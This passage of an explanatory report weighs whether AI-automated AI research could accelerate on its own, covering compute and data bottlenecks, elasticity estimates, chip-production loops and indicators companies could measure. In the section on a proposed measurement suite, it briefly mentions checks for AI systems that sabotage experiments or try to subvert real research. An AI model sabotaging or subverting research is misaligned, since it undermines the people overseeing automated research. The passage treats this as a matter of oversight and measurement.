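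Ord's minimum time for a round of feedback and Burtsev's finite runway, both described earlier, could weaken or end a self-sustaining acceleration. So could shortages of what AI research needs besides clever researchers, such as chips for experiments, good training data and human judgement.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. If AI can do the work of a million researchers but the company has no more chips than before, most of that capacity may sit idle until chips are free to run experiments.

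How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits total research effort, however much there is of the other. The table shows how much research effort rises when cognitive labour (thinking by people or AI) increases but compute for experiments doesn't, assuming that the two matter equally at the start.

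| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 330-fold | No limit |

The second row matches a case in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers makes software progress only about 30 times faster. That would be an enormous increase, but adding more researchers could not speed up progress any further.

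*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to feedback once AI can do everything a human researcher does. If the inputs are substitutes, growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, as in Jones's model with full automation. If they are complements, research effort eventually stops rising, so growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning improvements get easier to find. But if β were negative, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

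#### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how AI companies had responded to prices. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 company-years. Compute got much cheaper relative to staff over that time. If the two are substitutes, companies should respond by spending a larger share of their money on compute. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

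Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, assuming that as models get larger, researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the next one. Instead of counting compute, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. By this count, experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, yet companies were spending a larger share on them. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

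Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. An estimate cited earlier implies a very different ratio: only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The staff figures also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

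The two results show that the disagreement is about whether small experiments remain informative as models grow. If they do, AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips, but probably not if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

#### Replies from those who expect an acceleration

One reply is that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude. If the two inputs were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now, but neither has. Davidson found this argument convincing against the simple model but less convincing against the version that counts near-frontier experiments.

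Forethought replies that better algorithms let the same experiment run on fewer chips. This helps in Whitfill and Wu's first model but not in their second, where experiments have to keep up with the largest AI model. A better algorithm makes that AI model more powerful by the same proportion, so the experiments still need just as many chips.

AI could also learn more from each experiment. If researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from an experiment a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage like this speeds up progress but doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large models. The *TasteVal* results are encouraging because the best model needed less than half as much compute as an expert, but the tasks were small.

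#### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AI researchers, each better than the best human. They conclude that the data and assumptions behind existing answers are less reliable than most people realise. For example, a company's headcount leaves out people outside the company whose ideas it uses. They think experiments are the best way to get better evidence.

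Cunningham and colleagues describe one such experiment, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare their progress. If extra researchers help much more when they also get extra compute, labour and compute are probably complements. The experiment would be expensive, but replacing some of the researchers with AI agents could make it cheaper.

Even a good experiment might not show whether research effort has a ceiling. In the table, ten times the labour raises research effort 2.8-fold with an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold with an elasticity of 1. Only the first case has a ceiling, but a company would struggle to tell the two apart.

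### Methods that only pay off at scale

A shortage of chips could also make new methods less valuable. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and reversed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, increased efficiency less than tenfold. The total was still below 100-fold after they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested.

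Much of the missing progress appeared when they trained larger models. To reach an easy target, a transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM. To reach a harder one, it needed only a 29th. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives:

- 352-fold from the switch to transformers;
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data;
- 2.6-fold from everything else.

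Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The first two grow with scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically.

Measured progress can continue even when nobody discovers anything. Suppose a company trains larger and larger models with the same modern design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as models grow. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the design's advantage would stay at twofold, so the measured rate of progress would be zero.

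If the stock of chips were fixed, these gains from scale would stop. Good new methods could also be harder to recognise, because a method that is excellent at large scale may look mediocre in a small test.

Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusively shown that past progress favoured large scales, but how strongly it did so is less certain. The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation. They are also sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. The study leaves out improvements since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

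Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that this limit could "very plausibly" block an explosion driven by software alone. It suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would also halve the doubling ratio. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate of 1.2 for that ratio, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Halving the estimate gives 0.6, well below the threshold of 1, but halving the top of the range gives 1.8, which is still above it. The main hope for a software-only acceleration is that researchers would find other kinds of method if compute stopped growing.

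### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gains that extra compute doesn't explain come from better training data, so calling them "algorithmic progress" is misleading. If he is right, an acceleration would depend on whether AI can keep improving the data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this claim. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest recipe and data cut it about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold cut expected from multiplying the separate gains.

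Most of these text collections are selections from the same archive of web pages. Researchers can remove the worst pages and find more of the best, but each round of filtering leaves less to gain, and nobody is producing another body of text as large as the web.

This result may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, an effect that tests on small models can't measure. And much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning instead of this first stage of training.

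Even if progress depends on data, AI may be able to improve the data. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data were easy to test by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Automated researchers should be good at that kind of work.

Forethought argues more generally that data will slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Better software gets the same capability from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments, so the amount of data doesn't have to grow. Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, and they also build training tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. It will also have to learn techniques it has just invented, without the millions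 of posts and programs from which today's models learned about transformers.

Forethought expects data problems to lengthen each step by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive steps would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion.

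The argument depends on the handicap staying the same at each step. If the first step took as long as expected, the second 50% longer and the third 125% longer, the steps would take 12, 13.5 and about 15 months, and progress would slow. Forethought gives good reasons to think that AI can make better data than any person could, but it has no measurements of whether making better data gets harder at each step. Data in many fields is already close to the level of human experts and progress hasn't obviously slowed, which supports the argument.

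### Wasted work and human judgement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI will become central to building AI, and that this will cause momentous changes within a few years. But he doesn't expect an explosion. He argues that an explosion would require models to keep improving their successors, each improvement to lead to a larger one, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent this, because putting more agents on a problem leads to more waste and repetition.

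An acceleration can still happen if the wasted share of work stays constant. If half the agents' work is always wasted, doubling the agents from 100 to 200 still doubles the useful research, from the work of 50 agents to the work of 100. But if 200 agents do the work of only 60, doubling them adds just 20%. In Jones's terms, λ is then about 0.26, and a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips would accelerate only if β were even lower. Lambert's objection is strongest if the wasted share grows with the number of agents, as he says it does. The apple-picking model suggests one way this could happen, since agents with the same abilities all run out of the same easy ideas.

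Lambert predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. This is hard to test without knowing the scale, because the same progress can look linear on the ECI and exponential on METR's time horizon.

People could also slow the acceleration. If AI lacks the judgement to choose good research problems, a fixed number of people will have to choose them for a growing number of agents, and they will eventually limit the pace. At first, though, having people and AI work together could speed up research. Forethought considers the point at which a company's AI systems would make as much progress on their own as its human researchers would on theirs. It guesses that the two together might achieve ten times as much as the people alone, because their strengths would be so different. The limit would become important later, if AI kept improving at everything except judgement.

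### Growth spurts

AI is unlikely to speed up every part of AI research equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results can be checked with little compute, such as making trained models run faster, and least where a test requires a large training run, as with a new architecture. They think this will probably produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

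Suppose a model's total compute cost is the sum of the costs of two necessary parts, so that

1 / total efficiency = 1 / efficiency of part one + 1 / efficiency of part two

If both parts have an efficiency of 2, the total is 1. If AI makes the second part ten times better, its efficiency is 20, and the total rises to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.82. However much AI improves the second part, the total can't exceed 2, because the first part's efficiency is still 2.

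Progress can accelerate impressively before it stalls. Suppose AI can improve the part of a process that uses 90% of the compute. It doubles that part's efficiency in a year, and each further doubling takes 25% less time than the last.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Total cost afterwards | Annual growth in total efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 55 | 82% |
| Second | 9 months | 32.5 | 102% |
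| Third | 6.8 months | 21.3 | 113% |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 15.6 | 107% |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 12.8 | 87% |
| Sixth | 2.8 months | 11.4 | 63% |

For more than two years, this looks like the start of an intelligence explosion. Then total growth slows, even though AI is improving its own part faster than ever, because most of what remains is the ten units that it can't reduce. For growth to speed up again, AI would have to start reducing those ten units too.

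An acceleration can also weaken or end when little room for improvement is left. A kernel is a small program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's maximum speed, no researcher, however intelligent, can make it more than twice as fast. AI agents have had some of their clearest successes in speeding up kernels, so those successes may be weak evidence of how long an acceleration would last. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

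### Acceleration in narrow skills only

Even if AI research accelerates, AI may not improve as quickly at everything else, because the self-improvement loop needs only the narrow skills that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ordinary scaling might be enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, while a lack of data holds it back in other kinds of work.

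Algorithms could be in a self-sustaining acceleration while AI's broad ability, meaning its usefulness in most jobs, improved more and more slowly. Suppose the loop strength is 1.2, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%, but each doubling also cuts the effect of further gains on broad ability by a third. The growth rate of broad ability then falls by about 23% with every doubling.

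Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow skills is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could solve long-standing problems in mathematics and lead to new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stays slow. They estimate that the overall effect of better algorithms on capability isn't shrinking, but they base this on the ECI, a benchmark-based index. Benchmarks only include tasks that can be scored, so the index could miss a slowdown in work that is hard to check.

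A narrow acceleration might spread to other kinds of work. An AI system that is only good at research could discover a learning method that needs far fewer examples, then use it to learn other jobs. Forethought expects this to happen. It points out that a network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, can master either game. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering but also works for abstract mathematics. If AI had a learning method as efficient as the human one, the data it needed could be collected quickly. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from in each occupation. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

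This is a reasonable argument that a good learning method would spread to other fields, but a less convincing one that AI would find such a method soon. Human learning shows that one is possible, but Forethought itself isn't sure that training a model from scratch will ever be as efficient. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them a competitive advantage. Forethought replies that an AI company could pay them well or promise to use the data only for them, but admits that some of these deals could fail.

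### The slower loops through chips

A fixed supply of compute limits experiments and scale, which is a large handicap for a software-only acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more compute. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the recent pace of overall progress.

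AI could also help increase the supply of compute. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop from a chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build more chips. The estimates below assume that each kind of work is fully automated. "Room" is how far each loop could raise effective compute before it approaches physical limits.

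| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | Trillion-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Million-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth | 80% |

The slower loops are the most likely to accelerate. In chip technology, computing power per dollar has doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which alone gives steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates if the robots also improve their own design and raw materials don't become too scarce.

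Estimates of how much room for improvement remains are much rougher than they look. For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that the first AI as capable as top human experts takes 10^29 calculations to train. They put human learning at about 10^24 calculations, which leaves room for a 100,000-fold improvement. They then add a further ten-million-fold improvement for methods better than the human brain, with very wide uncertainty. Without this second step, software would have no more room for improvement than chip production.

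An acceleration could therefore end in one loop and begin again in another. In one of their scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows. The chip loops later start slowly and eventually become extremely fast. In another scenario, the software loop is never strong enough to accelerate by itself. Growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, and then all three loops together speed it up. Software could also advance so far within months that it shortens the delays in making chips, and then there might be no visible pause between the software and chip accelerations.

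More chips would allow more experiments and the use of methods that need large scale. But factories and data centres need land, power and permission to build, and the percentages above leave out obstacles like regulation. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could greatly delay the chip-production loop, but it would have much less effect on a software loop running on chips a company already owns.

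## Which observations would tell the two apart

If AI progress kept speeding up for several years at a company whose staff and compute stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. The leading companies keep adding both, so for now we have to rely on less direct signs.

| Sign | If outside inputs drive progress | If acceleration sustains itself | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
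|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth while compute and staff stay flat | It slows | It keeps rising | The company, or outsiders if it publishes its inputs | Ideas still arrive from rivals, and the company may move chips from customers to research |
| Research productivity added by each capability gain | Too little to make up for harder problems | More than enough, and often rising | The company | Staff overestimate their gains, and a rising figure can still be too low |
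| Length of a development cycle | It shortens when the company buys more chips | It can shorten with the same chips and staff | The company | Frequent releases can come from overlapping projects |
| Leader's gap over followers | It follows differences in spending | It can widen without extra spending | Anyone, for released models | Shared improvements close the gap, and secrecy can widen it |
| Spread from narrow to broad skills | Each field improves as companies pay for data and training in it | Research skills speed up first, and others may follow without new data | Anyone can test the skills, but only the company knows what data it bought | Most benchmarks cover work that is easy to check |

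A productivity gain can rise and still be too small to sustain AI progress on its own. Suppose each extra ECI point used to make research 5% more productive, then 7%, and now 9%. AI is becoming more useful, but 9% is still below the 15% or so that Cunningham and colleagues estimate is necessary, so progress would slow if staff and compute stopped growing. A steady 20% per point would be enough. Burtsev considers the most informative signal to be whether each gain in AI's research ability is getting better at producing the next one. That shows whether the feedback loop is strengthening, but we also need the size of the productivity gain to know whether it has passed the threshold.

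Self-accelerating improvement doesn't require shorter development cycles, because progress can also accelerate if each cycle brings bigger gains than the last. Release dates are also a poor guide to cycle length, because a company with three teams could release a model every three months even if each model took nine months to build.

To test whether narrow skills are spreading to other fields, a company could look at fields for which it had bought no new data. If its models suddenly got much better at accounting after an advance in learning methods, and it hadn't paid for any accounting examples, that would suggest the skills had spread, whereas improvement after a large purchase of accounting data would not.

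### The gap between leaders and followers

Open models are the easiest followers for outsiders to study because anyone can download them. People usually measure their lag in months, as the time since the leader reached the best open model's current score. This measure can hide much of a leader's acceleration.

Suppose a follower is 7 ECI points behind the leader and both gain 14 points a year, so the follower lags by six months. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. After a year the gap has tripled to 21 points, but the lag has grown only to nine months, because the leader now gains more points each month. We should therefore track the gap in points as well as the lag in months.

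A gap can also shrink during a real acceleration. In the earlier example based on Burtsev's model, two laboratories each had a reproduction number of 0.7 and passed on 0.4 of their gains to each other. Suppose one of them finds an improvement that puts it one unit ahead of its expected path:

| Round of feedback | Laboratory that found it | Other laboratory | Gap | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
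| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

The combined gain grows by 10% a round, while the gap shrinks by 70%. The effect of the discovery is spreading and growing, but anyone who watched only the gap would think it was dying out.

A wide gap between the leader and its rivals doesn't prove a self-improvement loop either, since the leader may just have bought more chips. A leader that keeps its best model for its own researchers can also look closer to its rivals than it is.

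### Two laboratories with the same chart

Two hypothetical laboratories each improved their best model by 15 ECI points last year. One tripled its staff, training compute and compute for experiments. The other added no staff or compute and relied on better AI researchers running on the same chips.

Public benchmarks can't tell them apart. But with the earlier estimate of 6.5 ECI points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, the laboratories' own records can:

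| | Expanding laboratory | Fixed-size laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| ECI gain | 15 points | 15 points |
| Growth in training compute | 3-fold | None |
| Points from training compute | 7.1 | 0 |
| Points from better methods | 7.9 | 15 |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3.4-fold | 10-fold |

The fixed-size laboratory has to improve its methods much faster because it gets no help from larger training runs. If it gets the same return to research as the expanding laboratory, its AI must have raised its total research effort about eightfold in a year.

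If both laboratories published the training compute of their models, outsiders could work out how much of the progress came from compute and how much from methods. They can already estimate some inputs, such as headcount from professional networking sites and compute from a company's spending.

Some plausible measures would miss the difference. For example, if wages and chip prices stayed the same, compute's share of research spending would be constant at both laboratories, because staff and compute grow together at one and neither grows at the other.

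#### Freezing the inputs

Now suppose the expanding laboratory also stops adding staff and compute. Improvements get harder to find at the same rate in both places, with a β of 0.4. To keep the comparison simple, AI adds nothing to research at the expanding laboratory, so its loop strength is 0.6. At the fixed-size laboratory, last year's records leave some doubt about whether the loop strength is slightly below 1, exactly 1 or slightly above it. These would be the yearly ECI gains:

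| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding laboratory, after the freeze | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Fixed-size laboratory, loop strength 0.95 | 14.2 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| Fixed-size laboratory, loop strength 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Fixed-size laboratory, loop strength 1.05 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 21.1 |

The freeze shows within a year that the expanding laboratory depended on outside inputs. Its rate of progress drops by roughly half at once because its training runs stop getting bigger, then fades as improvements get harder to find.

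It takes longer to find out whether the fixed-size laboratory is accelerating. A steady 15 points a year with flat inputs would be remarkable, but only exponential growth. In the first year, the fading and accelerating cases differ by less than 2 points, which is small compared with the 5-point width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the industry's recent pace. By the third year, they differ by more than 9 points. In research productivity, the difference is between 13% and 17% per ECI point, so it would be hard to tell which case applied even with a careful staff survey.

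During a real freeze, the rest of the industry would keep spending and the frozen laboratory would keep learning from it, so the laboratory's progress would look more self-sustaining than it was. A freeze would also put a company at a disadvantage against its competitors.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable AI raises productivity. A company could give several research teams the same staff and compute for six months, but let only half of them use its newest model. This would show how much a better model helps research, which is the least certain part of the loop. It wouldn't show whether the teams' discoveries improved the next model.

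### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements. Four concern only whether people can keep control of automated research: whether a company's checks would catch an AI system told to sabotage experiments, how models behave in tests for misaligned behaviour, how often AI-generated work contains defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. The other ten bear on how much research AI does or how fast AI is improving:

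| Measurement | Ease | Commercial sensitivity | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low | Real research has vaguer goals |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | It doesn't show what caused the fall |
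| Staff surveys | High | Low | Opinions may not match output |
| AI's role in major decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may play down AI's part |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time spent isn't output |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies may hire more people until AI can do everything |
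| Compute by type of use | Moderate to high | High | Customer demand also changes it |
| Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the rules |

Benchmark scores and staff surveys are the measurements companies can share most comfortably, but they are among the least useful for our question. A breakdown of compute would be more useful, but it would also reveal a great deal to competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Companies might also understate automation if they feared government intervention, so independent organisations should check the figures or collect some of them.

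Chan and colleagues warn that many of these measures lag behind events, and that progress may not rise in proportion to automation. By Amdahl's law, for example, research could run at most 20 times as fast as the unassisted pace when AI does 95% of the work, and at most 100 times as fast when it does 99%.

#### Data that would fill in the formula

Cunningham and colleagues choose their requests to fit their formula for loop strength. They consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and AI researchers, and how much AI contributes directly, for example its share of technical advances.

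The spending shares matter because they determine how fast total research effort is growing. In the formula, its growth is the average growth of the inputs, weighted by what the company spends on each, with all growth rates in natural logarithms. Suppose:

- staff take 30% of spending and double in a year;
- experiments take 60% and triple;
- AI researchers take 10% and grow tenfold.

Research effort then triples. If the shares were instead 20% for staff, 50% for experiments and 30% for AI researchers, the same growth in each input would quadruple effort. If efficiency tripled in both cases, the return to research would be 1 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Nobody outside the companies knows which shares are more accurate.

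Companies could instead publish total research spending with an index of the prices they pay for staff and compute. Growth in spending minus growth in prices gives growth in research effort. No standard price index would work, because compute quickly gets cheaper while researchers don't.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes would show how much progress depends on ever larger training runs. To find out whether a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers, a company could ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the answers were 20%, 40% and 100%, doubling both would help much more than the separate gains suggest, which would make an acceleration on a fixed supply of chips less likely. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but they are much easier to get.

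#### Following a gain through the loop

Burtsev wants to measure how improvements pass from one generation of AI to the next. His list includes the effect of better AI on later research, the share of that gain passed on to successor systems, the length of each development cycle, research output for a given amount of resources, how quickly research gets harder, and how much laboratories gain from one another.

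He also proposes a measure of research capability based on cost. A company would choose a fixed set of research tasks, a required quality and fixed prices, then record the lowest cost of completing each task every year. The increase in capability is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which each task's cost fell. If one task becomes ten times cheaper and another twice as cheap, and both have equal weight, the increase is about 1.5, equivalent to a 4.5-fold fall in cost. This avoids the arbitrary units of most benchmarks, but the tasks have to remain relevant, because the measure would also rise if a company cut the cost of research that nobody needs any more.

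A company could measure what share of AI-generated improvements reaches successor systems by tracking 100 that worked in small tests. If only ten made it into the next model, most of AI's apparent contribution would not have reached that model. The company would have to weight the improvements by size, because one large improvement can matter more than the other 99.

Ord asks frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (in which a model learns from a large body of data) and the reinforcement learning that follows. With these figures, we could tell whether a shorter doubling time came from faster rounds or from bigger gains in each round. Companies would need a common definition of generation time. A sensible one would run from when an AI-found improvement first passes a test to when a model containing it begins to do research.

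### Newman's early indicators

The software engineer Steve Newman suggested four simpler indicators during the GPT-4 era, in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He argued that feedback often returns less than people put in. For example, a company that spends $10 million a year on manufacturing might pay $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't finance an endless series of further improvements.

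His indicators still work well as a checklist, and the evidence on them is now mixed:

- **Progress compared with research spending.** Newman counted progress that needs exponentially growing investment as evidence against an explosion. The industry still fits that description, although METR found a speed-up at Anthropic that faster growth in compute didn't explain.
- **The level of work AI does.** He was watching for AI to move from routine coding to improving training algorithms or designing new architectures. Agents have since improved training code and designed experiments, but they still do poorly on open-ended questions.
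- **Dependence on human data.** He thought self-improvement would never have a large impact until AI no longer needed it. That now looks too strong, because companies still pay experts for data while AI does a growing share of their research.
- **The cost of running AI.** Self-improvement works best if AI is much cheaper than human researchers. The best model in *TasteVal* was far cheaper than an expert, but METR's agents were cheaper than people only for small gains.

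Newman treated higher-level AI work as necessary but not sufficient for an explosion. He thought even superhuman AI researchers might not overcome the rising difficulty of progress, though he also considered rapid acceleration possible at that stage. Comparing progress with spending is the most useful of the four because it comes closest to testing what would happen if spending levelled off.

### Nordhaus's tests of the whole economy

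In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) modelled how information technology and AI could push the economy past a point after which growth rises sharply. He then worked out what economic data should look like if that point were near.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a typical simulation in which labour is constant and technology makes capital 10% more productive every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25, so capital can replace labour fairly easily and takes a growing share of income. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

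Some rough arithmetic shows why. With labour constant, output grows at capital's share of income multiplied by the growth of effective capital. If the stock of capital grows as fast as output, this gives:

growth of output = 10% × capital's share ÷ labour's share

If a third of income goes to capital, the economy grows by 5% a year. If half does, it grows by 10%, and if 80% does, it grows by 40%. Growth increases without limit as capital's share approaches 100%.

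Nordhaus used six tests for whether a singularity is approaching. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two of them: productivity growth should speed up, and capital's share of income should approach 100%. Productivity growth was slowing. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, in four of the six tests the best estimates had the opposite sign from the prediction. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity wasn't near, meaning not before 2100. The published version of the paper (2021) came out before ChatGPT.

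The tests are a good precedent because they compare specific predictions with data. But they would detect a feedback loop in AI research very late. A few companies could accelerate their own research for years before it visibly affected national productivity, and an acceleration in narrow skills might have little effect even after that. The negative results are therefore evidence against an economic singularity at the time, but not against a feedback loop inside AI companies today.

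Chan and colleagues apply the capital-share test to a single laboratory by measuring compute's share of its research spending. They also mention a broader version by the economist Philip Trammell, which measures how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A laboratory might spend 95% of its budget on compute and still depend on thousands of people who make chips and build power stations. Its research would then be much less automated by Trammell's measure than by compute's share of spending.

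### The limit on what data can settle

Better measurements would help with all these questions, but we still couldn't be certain whether a singularity was coming. As Ord showed, that also depends on levels of capability nobody has reached.

Two processes that start with a capability of 1 and a growth rate of 1 a year would each nearly triple in a year if that rate held.

- **Early acceleration.** The loop strength is 1.2 until capability reaches 1,000, and exactly 1 after that. Growth speeds up for 3.7 years. It then settles at more than 50-fold a year, and there is never a singularity.
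- **Early slowdown.** The loop strength is 0.8 until capability reaches 1,000, and 1.2 after that. Growth slows for almost 15 years, then speeds up and reaches a singularity about 20 years later.

Someone could measure both processes perfectly until they reached 1,000 and still predict both endings wrongly by assuming that the loop strength would stay the same. Real measurements are also noisy, and near the threshold a small error changes the prediction from slowing to accelerating.

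The measurements would still be limited evidence for or against a singularity. In Ord's model, proof that a round of feedback can't get shorter than some minimum would rule out a singularity, whatever the growth data looked like.

Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to establish than a singularity, because the claim can cover a limited period. The two-laboratory case illustrates what a convincing result would look like. Suppose a company's staff and compute stayed flat for three years, its yearly ECI gain rose from 16 points to 21, and independent auditors confirmed that it hadn't borrowed the improvements from rivals. We could then say that AI's own contribution had sustained an acceleration over that range, with a loop strength of about 1.05. We could reasonably expect faster progress the following year, but we wouldn't know how long the acceleration would last.
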